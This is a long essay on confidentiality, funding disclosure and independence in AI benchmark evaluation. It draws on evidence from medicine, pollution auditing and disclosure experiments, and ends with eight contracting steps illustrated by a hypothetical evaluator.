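The number of hidden variants matters only for some rankings. Yang and Chen (2026), in *How Sensitive Are LLM Leaderboard Claims to Hidden Model Selection?*, calculated how many hidden variants a company could have tested without undermining its published lead. On a fixed set of questions, similar models tend to make the same mistakes, so testing many of them gives a company fewer chances of a lucky score than testing the same number of unrelated models. In Yang and Chen's scenarios, 27 related variants were equivalent to between 5 and 19 independent attempts.

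Yang and Chen then examined 394 pairs of adjacently ranked models on another site, the Open LLM Leaderboard. In 391 pairs, the lead was too small to be statistically convincing even if the company had tested only one model. One of the other three leads became unconvincing if the company had tested as few as three models. For most neighbouring models on that site, chance is therefore a bigger problem than secrecy. But when a lead is large enough to be meaningful, readers may need to know how many models the company tested privately before they can believe it.

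*SOTA or Luck?* (2026) points out that a ranking favours lucky models even when the test questions are kept secret and every model takes the test only once.

### What contributors agree to

People who write or judge test material cannot consent to a use they do not know about. FrontierMath's contributors were paid specialists, while Chatbot Arena depends on volunteers, whose questions are valuable to developers. A developer that runs its own model receives every question volunteers put to that model, and can collect more by entering more variants. Singh and colleagues collected 5.9% of the site's questions with one variant and 19.4% with three.

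They also found that raising the share of Arena data in a model's training from zero to 70% increased its win rate on ArenaHard, a test built from similar questions, from 23.5% to 49.9%. LMArena objects that the same gain might not appear on the live site, because ArenaHard has 500 fixed questions and an AI judge. The result still suggests that volunteers are giving developers something valuable.

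Some secrecy towards these volunteers is reasonable. If they knew which company had built a model, they might vote for the brand, so the site has to hide the name until they have voted. The site can still tell volunteers in advance how companies will use their questions. Arena's policy, for example, states that developers of unreleased models receive conversation data to help improve those models.

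### How readers react to disclosure

Disclosure helps only if readers know what to do with the information. Most experiments on this question come from medicine. Kesselheim and colleagues (2012) showed physicians summaries of trials of three imaginary drugs, randomly varying the quality of the trial and the stated source of funding. Of the 503 physicians in their sample, 269 took part. NEJM Clinician reports that the physicians distinguished well between strong and weak methods, but had less confidence in a trial, and were less willing to prescribe the drug, if a pharmaceutical company had funded the trial. They had the most confidence in trials funded by the National Institutes of Health, a US government agency.

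The physicians marked down industry trials whatever their quality. According to the Petrie-Flom Center (2012), this worried the researchers, who thought a trial's credibility should depend mainly on the rigour of its methods. Their concern is reasonable if readers can judge the methods for themselves, but some extra doubt is justified if a company has influenced choices that the summary does not mention.

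Other experiments have not found the same effect, so doctors do not reliably distrust a study when they learn that a company paid for it. *Reporting funding source or conflict of interest in abstracts*, a 2014 trial with general practitioners, found that these disclosures had no significant effect on their confidence in a study's conclusions. In *The effects of industry funding and positive outcomes in the interpretation of clinical trial results* (2019), funding statements did not clearly change the judgement of Dutch psychiatrists.

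Readers of a secret benchmark have less information than these doctors, who could at least read a description of the methods, and may therefore give more weight to the funder's identity. When evaluators name the funder, they can also publish evidence of rigour, such as scores on tasks the funder has never seen.

Disclosure may also affect the person who makes it. Cain, Loewenstein and Moore (2005), in *The Dirt on Coming Clean*, tested this by asking students to guess the value of jars of coins with the help of an adviser. According to Cain's dissertation of the same name, 147 students took part, each as a guesser or an adviser. Advisers examined each jar closely, while guessers saw it for about ten seconds from three feet away. Guessers earned more when their guesses were accurate. So did some advisers, but others earned more when the guesses were too high, and the researchers disclosed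 this conflict to only some of the guessers.

| Adviser's incentive | Average value suggested |
|---|---|
| Paid for an accurate guess | $16.48 |
| Paid for a high guess, undisclosed | $20.16 |
| Paid for a high guess, disclosed | $24.16 |

In one experiment, people guessed how much money was in jars, with advice from someone who had a conflict of interest. Guessers who knew about the conflict did not discount the advice enough, and they earned less than those who did not know. Loewenstein, Cain and Sah (2011) offer two explanations in *The Limits of Transparency*. Advisers may exaggerate to make up for the expected distrust, or they may feel less obliged to be honest with someone who has been warned.

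In a later experiment by the same group, advisers recommended one of two dice games and could profit if the other person chose the worse one. The bad advice was followed by 52% of people when advisers concealed their interest and 81% when they disclosed it, even though people reported trusting the advice less after disclosure. The people advised felt uncomfortable appearing to accuse the adviser of corruption. That discomfort is unlikely to affect someone reading a leaderboard alone, but it could affect a journalist or official who deals with an evaluator regularly.

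Some later studies were more favourable to disclosure, particularly when advisers had reputations to protect or faced punishment. Cain and Banker (2020), in *Do Conflict of Interest Disclosures Facilitate Public Trust?*, object that these experiments made it unrealistically obvious when an adviser was lying, whereas most real bias is unintentional. Both lying and unintentional bias can affect benchmarks. Outsiders can expose a false score by rerunning the test, but only if it is public, and even then they may not notice that an evaluator has unconsciously chosen tasks that suit a client.

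The coin experiment is weak support for secrecy. Advisers with an undisclosed conflict still gave suggestions that averaged $3.32 above their own private estimates, and the guessers had no reason to suspect it. When the conflict was disclosed, advisers went more than $7 above their estimates. Loewenstein and colleagues still consider disclosure desirable because people deserve accurate information, but they warn against treating it as a substitute for removing the conflict. Similarly, an evaluator that has published a funding statement may feel less need to keep the funder away from the test.

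*A literature review of non-financial conflicts of interest in healthcare research* (2025) found that most authors consider disclosure necessary but insufficient. Members of the public also do not always understand what is disclosed. In focus groups for *A very first clue on the subject* (2026), many participants welcomed statements about funding, but one could not see why a researcher's seat on a biotechnology company's advisory board was a conflict. FrontierMath's phrase "supported by OpenAI" likewise does not explain to benchmark readers why the support might be a conflict.

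### Finding out late

When people discover a hidden tie, they may also distrust results that the tie did not affect. This can be reasonable. Suppose, with invented figures, that a reader thinks 90% of evaluators are careful, and that 10% of careful evaluators and 60% of careless ones hide a funder. If an evaluator turns out to have hidden its funder, the chance that it is careful falls from 90% to 60% (0.09 out of 0.15), so the reader has reason to doubt all its published work, including what is sound. The drop would be smaller if standard contracts forced careful evaluators to hide funders as well.

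The best evidence of how secrecy affects trust comes from individual disputes. OpenAI's hidden role made people question o3's FrontierMath score, and Epoch could not settle the matter because its holdout set was not ready. When people questioned Meta's entry, LMArena had more evidence to offer. It publicly released over 2,000 of the contests and added the publicly available version of the model. Both organisations had to defend their work after the scores had made headlines.

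None of the experiments on doctors or advisers compares prompt disclosure with later discovery by someone else, so the size of the additional damage is unknown. Kesselheim's results show that prompt disclosure can reduce a sound study's credibility. An evaluator that expects this loss has a motive to stay silent and hope that nobody finds out.

### The Canadian position

The Canadian AI Safety Institute favours openness with specific exceptions. Its guide, published by its parent department, Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada, says evaluators should "maximize transparency" by default. At a minimum, they should explain what the test is for and how it works, identify the model and its settings, describe the limits of the results and report possible conflicts of interest. How much detail they should give depends on the system's risks and potential impact.

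The guide lists three kinds of information to consider withholding: hazardous datasets, adversarial methods that could help attackers, and test sets at risk of contamination. It also recommends telling the public enough to understand the results without showing them how to misuse the model. Governments and other trusted bodies may receive more sensitive material under suitable controls, and developers may need full details of a weakness to fix it. An evaluator that finds a way around a model's safeguards could therefore send the method to the developer and tell the public only that the method exists.

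The guide's examples of what to withhold do not include trade secrets or unreleased products, although NDAs commonly cover both. The guide also does not explain what an evaluator should do if its contract forbids one of the minimum disclosures. The international network that the institute belongs to agrees that evaluations should be transparent, but UK AISI lists what to share and what to withhold as a question that is still open.

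## What makes an evaluator independent

A reader who knows that a developer paid for a test still has to judge whether the evaluator was free to report a bad score. The answer depends on how much power the developer has over the evaluator. An evaluator is independent of a developer if it meets four conditions:

1. The developer does not control the evaluator's money.
2. The developer does not control the method or the report.
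3. The developer cannot punish an unwelcome finding by withdrawing future access.
4. The evaluator's staff have no disqualifying personal ties to the developer.

An evaluator can meet some of these and fail others, and most of them are matters of degree.

### What the conditions require

An evaluator can take a developer's money and remain independent if it could afford to lose that client. Brundage and colleagues want AI auditors to avoid relying heavily on any one company, and note that other fields typically limit one client's share to 10% or 15% of a firm's annual fees. Under those limits, an evaluator with $4 million in annual fees could accept up to $400,000 or $600,000 a year from one developer. They suggest that AI may need a higher limit because so few companies build the most advanced models. Outsiders can check whether an evaluator is within a limit only if they know the sums,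 and Epoch, for one, does not publish what companies pay it.

A developer can also shape an evaluation without changing the final report. It may choose the tasks, decide which version of the model to supply, or set a deadline too short for a thorough test. Evaluators rarely get more than a few weeks and often get only days, according to Brundage and colleagues. They recommend that auditors choose their own measures and criteria and be free to widen an inquiry if they find something unexpected. Companies could still correct factual errors, which is harmless as long as the evaluator decides what counts as an error.

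The condition on future access is probably the hardest to meet. Nobody can test an unreleased model without the developer's cooperation, so an evaluator that hopes to test the next model has a reason to avoid offending the developer, even without a threat. Brundage and colleagues warn that evaluators may soften their conclusions for this reason. In *Who Should Develop Which AI Evaluations?*, Thurnherr, Trager and colleagues raise a similar concern about evaluators that need repeat business from AI companies. Both papers base the concern on incentives and do not measure how often it happens. The pressure is weaker for released models, because an evaluator can usually buy access like any other customer.

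Personal ties include shares in the developer, a recent job there or the hope of a future one. A tie disqualifies an evaluator if disclosing it would not be enough. Many AI specialists own shares in AI companies, and former employees of a private company may be unable to sell theirs quickly. Banning all of them could leave too few qualified evaluators. Brundage and colleagues therefore propose that the person leading an assessment should own no shares in the company directly, and that other team members should disclose any they hold. A recent employee could still help with a narrow technical question.

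### Independence and disclosure

Disclosure tells readers about an arrangement but does not change it. When Epoch announced that xAI had paid for its test of Grok 4, readers could take the payment into account, but xAI was still Epoch's client. An evaluator can also be independent without publishing its findings. Some governments test AI models without taking the developers' money, yet they seldom publish their assessments, as Brundage and colleagues point out. Unpublished assessments may be useful to officials, but they give the public no results to judge.

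The US National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA) treats independence and disclosure as separate needs in *Independent Evaluations* (2024). It calls independence crucial to public trust in an evaluation, and it wants auditors to disclose the scope and method of their work so that people can understand and compare the results. AEF-1, a standard that a group of AI evaluators published in December 2025, also covers both.

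### Four invented evaluators

A university group that takes no money for testing a developer's models and writes its own report still depends on the developer if it will need early access to the next model in a year. The developer could end the group's research by ignoring its request for access. The group would be safer if it got next year's access in writing before testing this year's model.

A firm that charges the developer $200,000 may be more independent than an unpaid group that relies on the developer for early access. Suppose the developer pays in advance, the contract guarantees publication, and the fee is 3% of the firm's income. If the firm doesn't need early access again, it has less to lose from a bad score than the unpaid group does. If the fee were 60% of its income, the contract would still protect this report, but a bad score could hurt the firm's chances of another contract.

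The condition on money, read literally, does not cover a donor who owns shares in the developer. A donor might give an evaluator $2 million a year and hold $200 million of the developer's shares. The developer would control none of the evaluator's money, but a 1% rise in the share price would earn the donor $2 million, as much as the annual grant. The condition should cover anyone with a large stake in the developer's success. A multi-year grant that the donor cannot withdraw would reduce the pressure on the evaluator, though the evaluator might still hope for a renewal.

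A competitor's money creates the opposite bias. If a developer pays an evaluator to test a rival's model, the rival has no control over the evaluator, so the evaluator may meet all four conditions with respect to the rival. But the evaluator still has a reason to make the rival look bad. On a benchmark that ranks many companies, an evaluator has to meet the conditions for each of them. A finding can still be true if the evaluator doesn't meet them. Most of the lead researchers who criticised Chatbot Arena worked for a company that competed on its leaderboard, and the site tightened its rules after they published.

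### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

Some of the best evidence that these conditions matter comes from an experiment that Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues ran with the environmental regulator in the Indian state of Gujarat, reported in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013). Since 1996, factories likely to pollute heavily had been required to hire and pay a private auditor, who measured their emissions and reported to the regulator.

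Everyone involved knew who paid. The state also had safeguards. An audit firm could not work for the same factory more than three years in a row, and it could lose its licence for filing a false report. Even so, regulators, auditors and factories told the researchers that the reports were unreliable. Auditors and factories said a report could cost as little as 10,000 rupees, or about $200. Proper measurements cost more, so some auditors had probably not taken them.

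The experiment covered 473 factories around Ahmedabad and Surat. For about half of them, chosen at random, the researchers made several changes at once. They assigned auditors randomly and paid them from a central fund. The fee was 45,000 rupees, enough to cover a proper audit, whereas the other factories reported paying about 24,000. Engineering colleges repeated 20% of the auditors' readings without warning. In the second year, the researchers also linked pay to accuracy. The most accurate half of the auditors earned 52,500 rupees per audit, and the least accurate quarter earned 35,000.

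Towards the end of the second year, the colleges took new measurements at a sample of factories in both groups. These approximate figures, which follow from the study's regressions, cover all the pollutants:

| Who chose and paid the auditor | Readings within the legal limit, according to auditors | Readings within the legal limit, according to the colleges |
|---|---|---|
| The factory | 85% | 56% |
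| The researchers, from a central fund | 67% | 62% |

The gap between the auditors' reports and the new measurements shrank from 29 percentage points to five. The results for airborne particles show how auditors had been misreporting. Auditors hired by factories reported only 7% of readings above the limit, while the colleges found 59% above it. Those auditors also reported 73% of readings just under the limit, low enough for a factory to pass but not so low as to look suspicious, while the colleges found 19% in that range.

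Fifteen of the 34 audit firms worked under both systems in the second year. Duflo and colleagues compared each of these firms' reports under the two systems and still found more honest reporting under the new one, so the result does not come from better firms joining it. Factories responded by cutting their pollution by an average of 0.21 standard deviations, and the dirtiest factories made the largest cuts.

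Duflo and colleagues introduced the changes as a package, so their experiment cannot show how much each one contributed. They argue that the changes depend on one another. A factory could cancel out the effect of higher pay with a bribe. Surprise checks would do little if lenient auditors went on winning customers, and random assignment would not help if the fee was too low to pay for the measurements. Anyone who wants to pay AI evaluators from a pooled fund, as several proposals would, should therefore also have someone check their work.

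### Company sponsorship of drug trials

Many of Gujarat's auditors apparently invented their readings, but in medicine, company funding is associated with favourable results even when a study's methods look sound. Cochrane, an organisation that reviews medical evidence, published *Industry sponsorship and research outcome* in 2017. It drew on 75 papers that compared company-sponsored studies of drugs and medical devices with other studies. The sponsored studies were 1.27 times as likely to find that the product worked (95% confidence interval 1.17 to 1.37). At that ratio, if 50 out of 100 other studies favoured a product, about 64 out of 100 sponsored ones would.

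Sponsored studies were 1.34 times as likely as other studies to reach a favourable overall conclusion, and their conclusions agreed with their results less often. The evidence on harmful side effects was too limited to show whether sponsorship made a difference.

The reviewers looked for the usual signs of a biased trial, such as poor random allocation or selective reporting of outcomes. Sponsored studies differed from the others only in doing better at blinding, which means concealing who receives which treatment. A standard checklist would therefore have missed the problem. A sponsor can influence a result before the trial begins by comparing its drug with a weak one, just as a developer could choose to test a skill that its model happens to have.

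None of this evidence comes from a randomised experiment. Companies may mainly sponsor trials of drugs they already expect to succeed, which would explain part of the gap in results. It would not explain why sponsored studies' conclusions match their own results less often. Cochrane concludes that an industry bias exists, but grades the evidence on results as moderate quality and the evidence on conclusions as low quality.

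### Betty Dong's contract

A sponsor can also block a study, as the maker of the thyroid drug Synthroid did in the 1990s. Rennie (1997) describes the case in *Thyroid Storm*, an editorial in the medical journal JAMA. In 1987 the company asked Betty Dong, a researcher at the University of California, San Francisco, to compare Synthroid with three competing products. Dong had published a favourable finding about the drug a year earlier, and both sides expected Synthroid to prove superior.

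Under a clause in the 1988 contract, Dong's data were "not to be published or otherwise released without written consent" from the company. Dong assumed that the clause was routine, but university policy prohibited it. A sponsor could have 30 days to comment on a paper, and 60 more if it wanted to file a patent, but no veto. Nobody at the university had checked the contract before she signed.

By the end of 1990 Dong's team had found that all four products were equivalent. Boots, which had bought the original company, spent the next four years attacking the study. Two university investigations found only minor faults in it. JAMA accepted the paper and scheduled it for 25 January 1995, but Dong withdrew it 12 days before publication. A university lawyer had earlier told her that the clause was unlikely to cause trouble, but a new lawyer now advised her that the university would not defend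 the researchers if Boots sued.

Boots was up for sale, and the chemical company BASF bought it that March for $1.4 billion. Company employees then published their own analysis of Dong's data, which reached the opposite conclusion and did not acknowledge her team. The company allowed Dong's paper to be published only after the *Wall Street Journal* reported the story and the US Food and Drug Administration pressured it. JAMA published the paper in April 1997. Dong's team had estimated that replacing Synthroid with the other products could save $356 million a year. The Los Angeles Times (1997) reported that the company apologised for suppressing the study but still called it poorly designed.

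The company also had financial ties to people who had not signed the contract. The American Thyroid Association received more than 60% of its commercial sponsorship from the drug's owner, and its members narrowly rejected a motion to ask the company to allow publication. Rennie had trouble finding expert reviewers without such ties. He also cites a survey of research centres run jointly by universities and industry, in which 35% of agreements let the sponsor delete information from publications and 53% let the sponsor delay publication.

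### Nancy Olivieri and the supply of a drug

Nancy Olivieri's dispute with the drug company Apotex was about access as well as publication. Olivieri, a specialist in blood diseases in Toronto, ran two trials of deferiprone, an experimental drug that removes excess iron from the body. A 2001 inquiry report published by the Canadian Association of University Teachers describes the contracts. The 1993 contract for the first trial let Apotex control communication of the data until a year after the trial ended, which university policy allowed. The 1995 contract for the second, longer trial had no such clause. Apotex could end either trial at any time.

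In early 1996 Olivieri saw signs in the longer trial that the drug was losing its effect. The hospital's ethics board accepted that she had to warn the patients. Apotex disputed the risk, stopped both trials on 24 May and threatened her with legal action if she told patients or anyone else. The contract for the longer trial had no confidentiality clause, but that did not protect her from the threat.

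When Apotex ended the trials, it also stopped supplying the drug. It agreed to resume for patients who seemed to be benefiting, then stopped again that autumn. Apotex went on funding other research by one of Olivieri's collaborators, who published papers calling the drug effective and safe without disclosing the company's support. Meanwhile, the university and Apotex were discussing what would have been the largest donation in the university's history. CAUT found that neither the university nor the hospital gave Olivieri effective support until 1999.

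Olivieri presented her findings at a scientific meeting despite the warnings. CAUT, the association that published the inquiry, had itself intervened in the dispute in 1999. An earlier review set up by the hospital had blamed Olivieri for not reporting a second risk to the ethics board, but the inquiry found that she had no duty to do so because the trials were already over. CAUT's *Supplement to the Report of the Committee of Inquiry* covers later decisions by three independent bodies and her exoneration.

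### The journal editors' rules

In 2001 editors from *JAMA*, *The Lancet*, *The New England Journal of Medicine* and other journals in the International Committee of Medical Journal Editors (ICMJE) agreed on a common response to such contracts. Their editorial, *Sponsorship, Authorship, and Accountability*, cites Rennie's account of the Dong case. It also explains that academic researchers accepted bad terms because they knew a sponsor could take its trial elsewhere; by 2000, commercial research firms were receiving 60% of the grants that US drug companies gave for trials.

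The editors announced that they would not publish a study if the sponsor had sole control of the data or could withhold publication. A sponsor could still review a paper for a fixed time, such as 30 to 60 days, to protect its patents. Authors had to describe the sponsor's role in designing the study, analysing the data and deciding to publish.

ICMJE later extended the rules in *Disclosure of Financial and Non-Financial Relationships and Activities, and Conflicts of Interest*, which tells authors to report any restrictions on publication and whether they had access to the data. A journal may ask to see the contract in confidence. Deliberately leaving out a relationship that the disclosure form asks about counts as misconduct. ICMJE (2026) has since added that contracts for sponsored research should explicitly give authors access to the supporting data.

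Contracts did not immediately follow the editors' rules. Duke Health reported a survey of medical centres in which only 1% of the median centre's contracts for multi-site trials guaranteed authors access to all the data. The figure was 50% for centres that coordinated such trials. Researchers without the full data could not check the results published under their names.

### How far the comparison with AI goes

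AI evaluators face much the same contractual problem that Dong did. The company with the most at stake chooses the evaluator, and both sides sign before anyone knows the result. Evaluators can adopt medicine's remedy almost unchanged by giving the company a fixed review period but no veto, and by disclosing any restriction on what they may publish. The review period may need to be shorter, though. Sixty days is a small delay for a drug trial that took years, but an AI developer could release a new model in that time and leave the evaluator with results for an outdated one.

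Benchmarks also need protection from contamination, because a model can score higher if its developer has seen the questions. Drug trials don't have this problem, since a drug works no better when its maker has read the trial plan. Medical editors worry mainly about researchers having too little access to the data, while an AI evaluator also has to worry about the sponsor having too much. A guaranteed right to publish would not have solved that problem for FrontierMath, where Epoch already had the right to publish scores.

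The journals could impose their rules because drug companies and researchers both wanted to publish in them. AI evaluators often publish on their own websites, and developers announce scores in their own launch material, so no editor can reject results produced under a restrictive contract. An evaluator that refuses bad terms may lose the work to one that accepts them, as happened to academic researchers in the 1990s.

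The Gujarat comparison is weakest on access. State rules required factories to submit an audit, and a factory that refused risked losing its water and electricity. AI developers mostly submit to evaluation by choice, as Brundage and colleagues note, so paying evaluators from a central fund would not stop a developer from denying one access after a bad report. Olivieri's position was closer to that of an evaluator testing an unreleased model, because the company whose product she criticised also controlled its supply.

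Surprise checks like those in Gujarat, where an engineering college re-measured the smoke from factory boilers, might work even better for benchmarks, because a second evaluator can give the same questions to the same model, whereas pollution changes from day to day. The second evaluator would need the secret questions and the exact version of the model, and Brundage and colleagues report that developers sometimes update a model during an evaluation or substitute a weaker one without notice. No one can re-measure a broad judgement in the same way, such as whether a company's safeguards are adequate. Paying evaluators for accuracy therefore makes more sense for benchmark scores than for assessments of a whole company.

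## Steps to take before signing

An evaluator can most easily change a confidentiality agreement before signing it, while the developer still wants the evaluator's help. The eight steps in this section can keep an evaluator from agreeing to secrecy it later regrets. A hypothetical commission illustrates how the steps work together.

Wrenfield is a nonprofit evaluator with six staff and an income of $1.4 million a year. In January 2027 a developer, Osterly, offers it a further $600,000 to build a benchmark of 400 accounting tasks, which 40 accountants will write. Osterly is preparing an accounting product and does not want its competitors to find out. Its lawyers propose this clause:

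> Wrenfield shall not disclose to any person, without Osterly's prior written consent, the existence or terms of this Agreement, the identity of Osterly, the Tasks, the Solutions or any results.

The clause applies the same rule to secrets that should be treated differently. Osterly has a lasting reason to protect the tasks, a temporary reason to hide its name, and no good reason to control the scores. The clause also has no end date, and its phrase "any person" includes the accountants.

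### 1. Publish a standing policy

An evaluator that publishes its conditions in advance can cite them when a developer asks for an exception, and the developer can see that its rivals face the same conditions. In the online discussion of FrontierMath, one reader urged Epoch to make its commitments legally binding, which would make them non-negotiable and Epoch more credible to outsiders.

Several evaluators already have policies that Wrenfield could copy. SecureBio, which tests AI models for biological risks, publishes its principles for assessments. Transluce, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, sets out its rules in its *Independence and Transparency Policy*. *ARC Prize Verified* explains how the ARC Prize Foundation, which makes ARC-AGI, tests models. The research nonprofit FAR.AI publishes its consulting rules in *We are committed to transparency*. METR, a nonprofit that studies whether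 developers could lose control of their AI systems, has the strictest rule on money.

| Evaluator | Money from AI developers | Terms it rules out |
|---|---|---|
| SecureBio | Covers the costs of some assessments | Payment that depends on results |
| Transluce | Allowed, with the share of revenue published | A funder's editorial control, or a ban on any area of research |
| ARC Prize Foundation | Donations, all disclosed | Withholding, editing or delaying results for a sponsor |
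| FAR.AI | At most 10% of revenue | Limits on commenting on publicly available models |
| METR | None, though it uses free access to models | Donations from employees of leading AI companies |

The policies differ on whose money they restrict. Transluce received nothing from AI companies in 2025, but 32% of its revenue came from the personal holdings of Anthropic employees and 6% from those of OpenAI employees, all as unrestricted donations. METR would have had to refuse these donations. FAR.AI caps funding from developers and charities acting for them, but its policy does not mention employees. A new evaluator should therefore say whether its rule covers money from employees and shareholders, and whether it covers free computing.

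A strict cap on income from one developer can prevent useful work. With $1.4 million of other income, Wrenfield could accept only about $156,000 a year from one developer under a 10% cap. It could spread Osterly's $600,000 over four years, or take it all at once and publish that one developer supplies 30% of its income. An evaluator may also be tempted to loosen its policy when a large offer arrives. SecureBio promises a time-stamped record of changes to its policy, so outsiders would at least notice.

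### 2. List everyone who will have access

"Osterly has access" could mean that three people can run a test or that every engineer can read the answers. Before discussing secrecy, Wrenfield draws up a list:

| Who | Tasks | Solutions | Results |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contributors | Those they write or check | Those they write or check | Published scores |
| Wrenfield's project staff | All 400 | All 400 | All |
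| Osterly's testing team | 280 | 280 | Its own tests and published scores |
| Osterly's training staff | None | None | Published scores |
| Other developers | Only as their models answer them | None | Published scores |
| The public | Ten separate examples | Ten separate examples | Published scores |

The list gives contributors something definite to agree to, which most of FrontierMath's mathematicians lacked.

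Drawing boundaries inside a large company is the hard part. Contractors may work for both Osterly's testing and training teams, and someone may move from testing to training halfway through the project. The contract should name the people or roles with access, cover contractors and subsidiaries, and require Osterly to report changes. It should also specify what happens if another company buys Osterly.

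Wrenfield also has to control its own staff's access. METR's *How we protect confidential information* (2026) explains that only researchers working on a model's evaluation can see the model's answers. Staff refer to an unreleased model by an animal codename, such as "playful-panda", even when everyone in the conversation knows which company made it. A six-person evaluator can't copy all of METR's security, but it can restrict a folder and keep a record of who opens it.

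### 3. Ask to disclose the arrangement from the start

Wrenfield now replaces the part of Osterly's clause that hides the relationship:

> The following facts are public from the date of signing: that Osterly is paying for the Benchmark, and how much; which Tasks and Solutions Osterly can see; who owns them; and which subjects this Agreement prevents Wrenfield from discussing.

Listing the facts that may be made public works better than shortening the definition of confidential information, because nobody has to work out later whether the definition covers the funder's name. Epoch's accounts of what its contract allowed were hard to reconcile.

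Ownership belongs on the list because an owner may be able to sell the tasks, publish them or stop others from using them. If Osterly insists on owning the tasks it has paid for, Wrenfield needs a permanent right to test any company's models on them. ARC Prize Foundation avoids the problem by giving sponsors no access to unpublished test material, whatever they contribute. That is easier for an organisation funded by donations than for one selling a commissioned benchmark.

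Wrenfield should also ask Osterly to disclose the arrangement, because many people will see a score only in the developer's launch material and will miss a note on the evaluator's website. Transluce requires AI developers to state that they paid for an evaluation, including when they use it to satisfy a regulator. METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* labels each model report "Partnership" or "No company involvement", a simple system that any evaluator could adopt.

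Osterly's lawyers will probably resist because their standard agreement makes everything confidential. Wrenfield can ask what harm each disclosure would do. Osterly can convincingly object only to disclosing its name, because that could alert competitors to the accounting product.

### 4. Set an end date if the name must wait

Wrenfield gives way on the name, and only for a limited time:

> Until the Naming Date, Wrenfield shall not publicly identify Osterly as the sponsor. It may say that an AI developer is the sponsor and may disclose all the other public facts. The Naming Date is the earliest of the launch of Osterly's accounting product, Osterly's first public use of a score on the Benchmark, and 30 November 2027.

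Once the product launches, Osterly no longer has a reason to hide its interest in accounting. The second condition stops Osterly from advertising a score on a benchmark that looks unconnected to it. The fixed date protects Wrenfield if Osterly delays or cancels the product. Unlike Epoch, Wrenfield doesn't have to ask permission when the date arrives.

ARC Prize Foundation uses a similar deadline for results. It publishes an unreleased model's score no later than 30 days after the model's release, and sponsors cannot add a further embargo. The rule sets no deadline for a model that the developer never releases, so an evaluator that adopts it should add a calendar date.

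Wrenfield also agrees to publish no scores before the Naming Date. If it published them while keeping Osterly's name secret, readers could not tell which company had seen the tasks. If it left out only Osterly's models, readers could guess the sponsor. Wrenfield plans to announce the benchmark on 1 September, so the scores will be at most three months late.

### 5. Tell contributors before they begin

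An accountant who learns of Osterly's involvement after writing ten tasks can object but can't take back the work. Before contributors start, Wrenfield should tell each of them in writing that the sponsor is an AI developer, and what that developer will own, which tasks it will see and how it may use them.

The policies of SecureBio, Transluce, ARC Prize Foundation and FAR.AI do not cover what contributors should know, so Epoch's promise after the FrontierMath dispute is the best model. People can still disagree about when to disclose. When someone asked about another benchmark Epoch was developing, an employee replied that the work had not yet reached a stage where major public disclosures were necessary. The questioner wanted to know immediately whether AI companies would get the data, because the answer might change their view of whether the project was worth doing.

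The sponsor's name is harder to share, because 40 accountants might not all keep it secret. Wrenfield proposes to tell it in confidence to each accountant who has signed an NDA, before any of them writes a task. If Osterly thought this too risky, Wrenfield could keep all the tasks until the Naming Date and then let contributors withdraw theirs. Osterly would then get the benchmark months later, and would lose about a tenth of the tasks if four accountants withdrew. Osterly therefore accepts the confidential briefing.

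### 6. Limit the developer's use of the tasks

OpenAI's promise to Epoch was verbal and covered only training. Wrenfield wants a written one that also covers the ways in which a company could use a test to guide development:

> Osterly shall not use the Tasks or Solutions to train or tune a model, to write or select training material, or to choose between versions of a model. Osterly may test up to four finished models a year on the 280 Tasks it holds and shall report each test to Wrenfield, which may publish the number of tests.

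Readers of the FrontierMath discussion disagreed about how much a written promise would achieve. One offered an even bet that OpenAI would refuse to give one. Another thought a binding promise would create more legal risk for the company if a whistleblower exposed a breach. A third wanted Epoch to state in writing whether OpenAI would use the problems internally to improve its models and, if not, why the company needed privileged access. Wrenfield should ask Osterly the same questions. If Osterly only wants to know how its finished models perform, Wrenfield could run every test itself.

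SecureBio shares much less with developers than Wrenfield does. It does not share solutions to its private tests, and it reports only overall results so that companies cannot work on particular tasks. It also adds canary strings, unusual text that makes leaked copies easier to find. A company paying $600,000 may expect more than a total score, which is why Wrenfield lets Osterly see 280 solutions.

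Wrenfield keeps the other 120 tasks, with their solutions, as a holdout set. It should choose them at random after contributors have finished all 400, so that the two groups are about equally difficult. If a model scores around 50%, a gap of more than about 11 points between its scores on the two groups would be hard to explain by chance. With only 50 held-out tasks, that threshold would be about 15 points.

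An evaluator who compares scores on two groups of tasks has to allow for any difference in difficulty between them. ARC Prize Foundation compares scores on public and semi-private tasks before it accepts a new result from an outside team. It allows a difference of up to 10 percentage points on the first version of ARC-AGI, where the public tasks are easier, but only 3 on the second, where the two groups are closer in difficulty.

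The held-out tasks still pass through Osterly's computers whenever Wrenfield tests an Osterly model there. ARC Prize Foundation requires every company to agree not to retain data from such tests, but it acknowledges that some material may leak over time and releases a new version of the benchmark roughly every year. Google DeepMind has begun to try a technical safeguard, running private benchmarks in cryptographically secure environments (Isaac, Messing and Lum, 2026, *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations*). Until small evaluators can use a similar safeguard, Wrenfield has to rely on a promise from Osterly to delete the data.

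### 7. Keep the final say over publication

The original clause would let Osterly suppress a bad score by withholding consent. Wrenfield's replacement gives Osterly time to protect real secrets:

> Wrenfield decides what to publish. It shall send Osterly a draft ten working days before publication. Osterly may ask Wrenfield to remove a specific passage that would reveal a Task, a Solution or an unannounced technical detail. Osterly may not ask it to remove a score or an unfavourable finding. If Osterly does not reply in time, Wrenfield may publish.

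SecureBio lets developers see its reports in advance and point out confidential business information, but gives them no authority to hide poor performance. FAR.AI may delay publication to prevent clear harm, for example until a company has fixed a security weakness, but it does not withhold findings to protect a company from its competitors.

When METR assessed the risks of AI agents used inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI in early 2026, it secured a right to publish. According to METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, the companies could decide which of their non-public information METR disclosed but could not veto the public report. They received a draft a week before publication as a courtesy. Some earlier agreements had required METR to get a company's approval before publishing.

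Disagreements are likely to be about what counts as a secret. A person with knowledge of past dealings told Reuters that information developers consider crucial intellectual property can overlap with information needed to judge a model's risk (*Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews*, 2026). The overlap should be smaller for an accounting benchmark, since a score reveals little about how a model works. If Osterly does not trust Wrenfield to decide what is secret, the contract could name a lawyer acceptable to both sides who must settle any dispute within five days.

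### 8. Decide which terms to refuse

Wrenfield's board should agree on its limits before the negotiations become difficult, because by then its staff may have turned down other work and the person leading the talks may depend on the commission for a salary. The board decides to refuse the commission if Osterly insists on approving scores, keeping contributors uninformed or hiding its name indefinitely. It is willing to negotiate over ownership, the length of the review and the number of tasks that Osterly can see.

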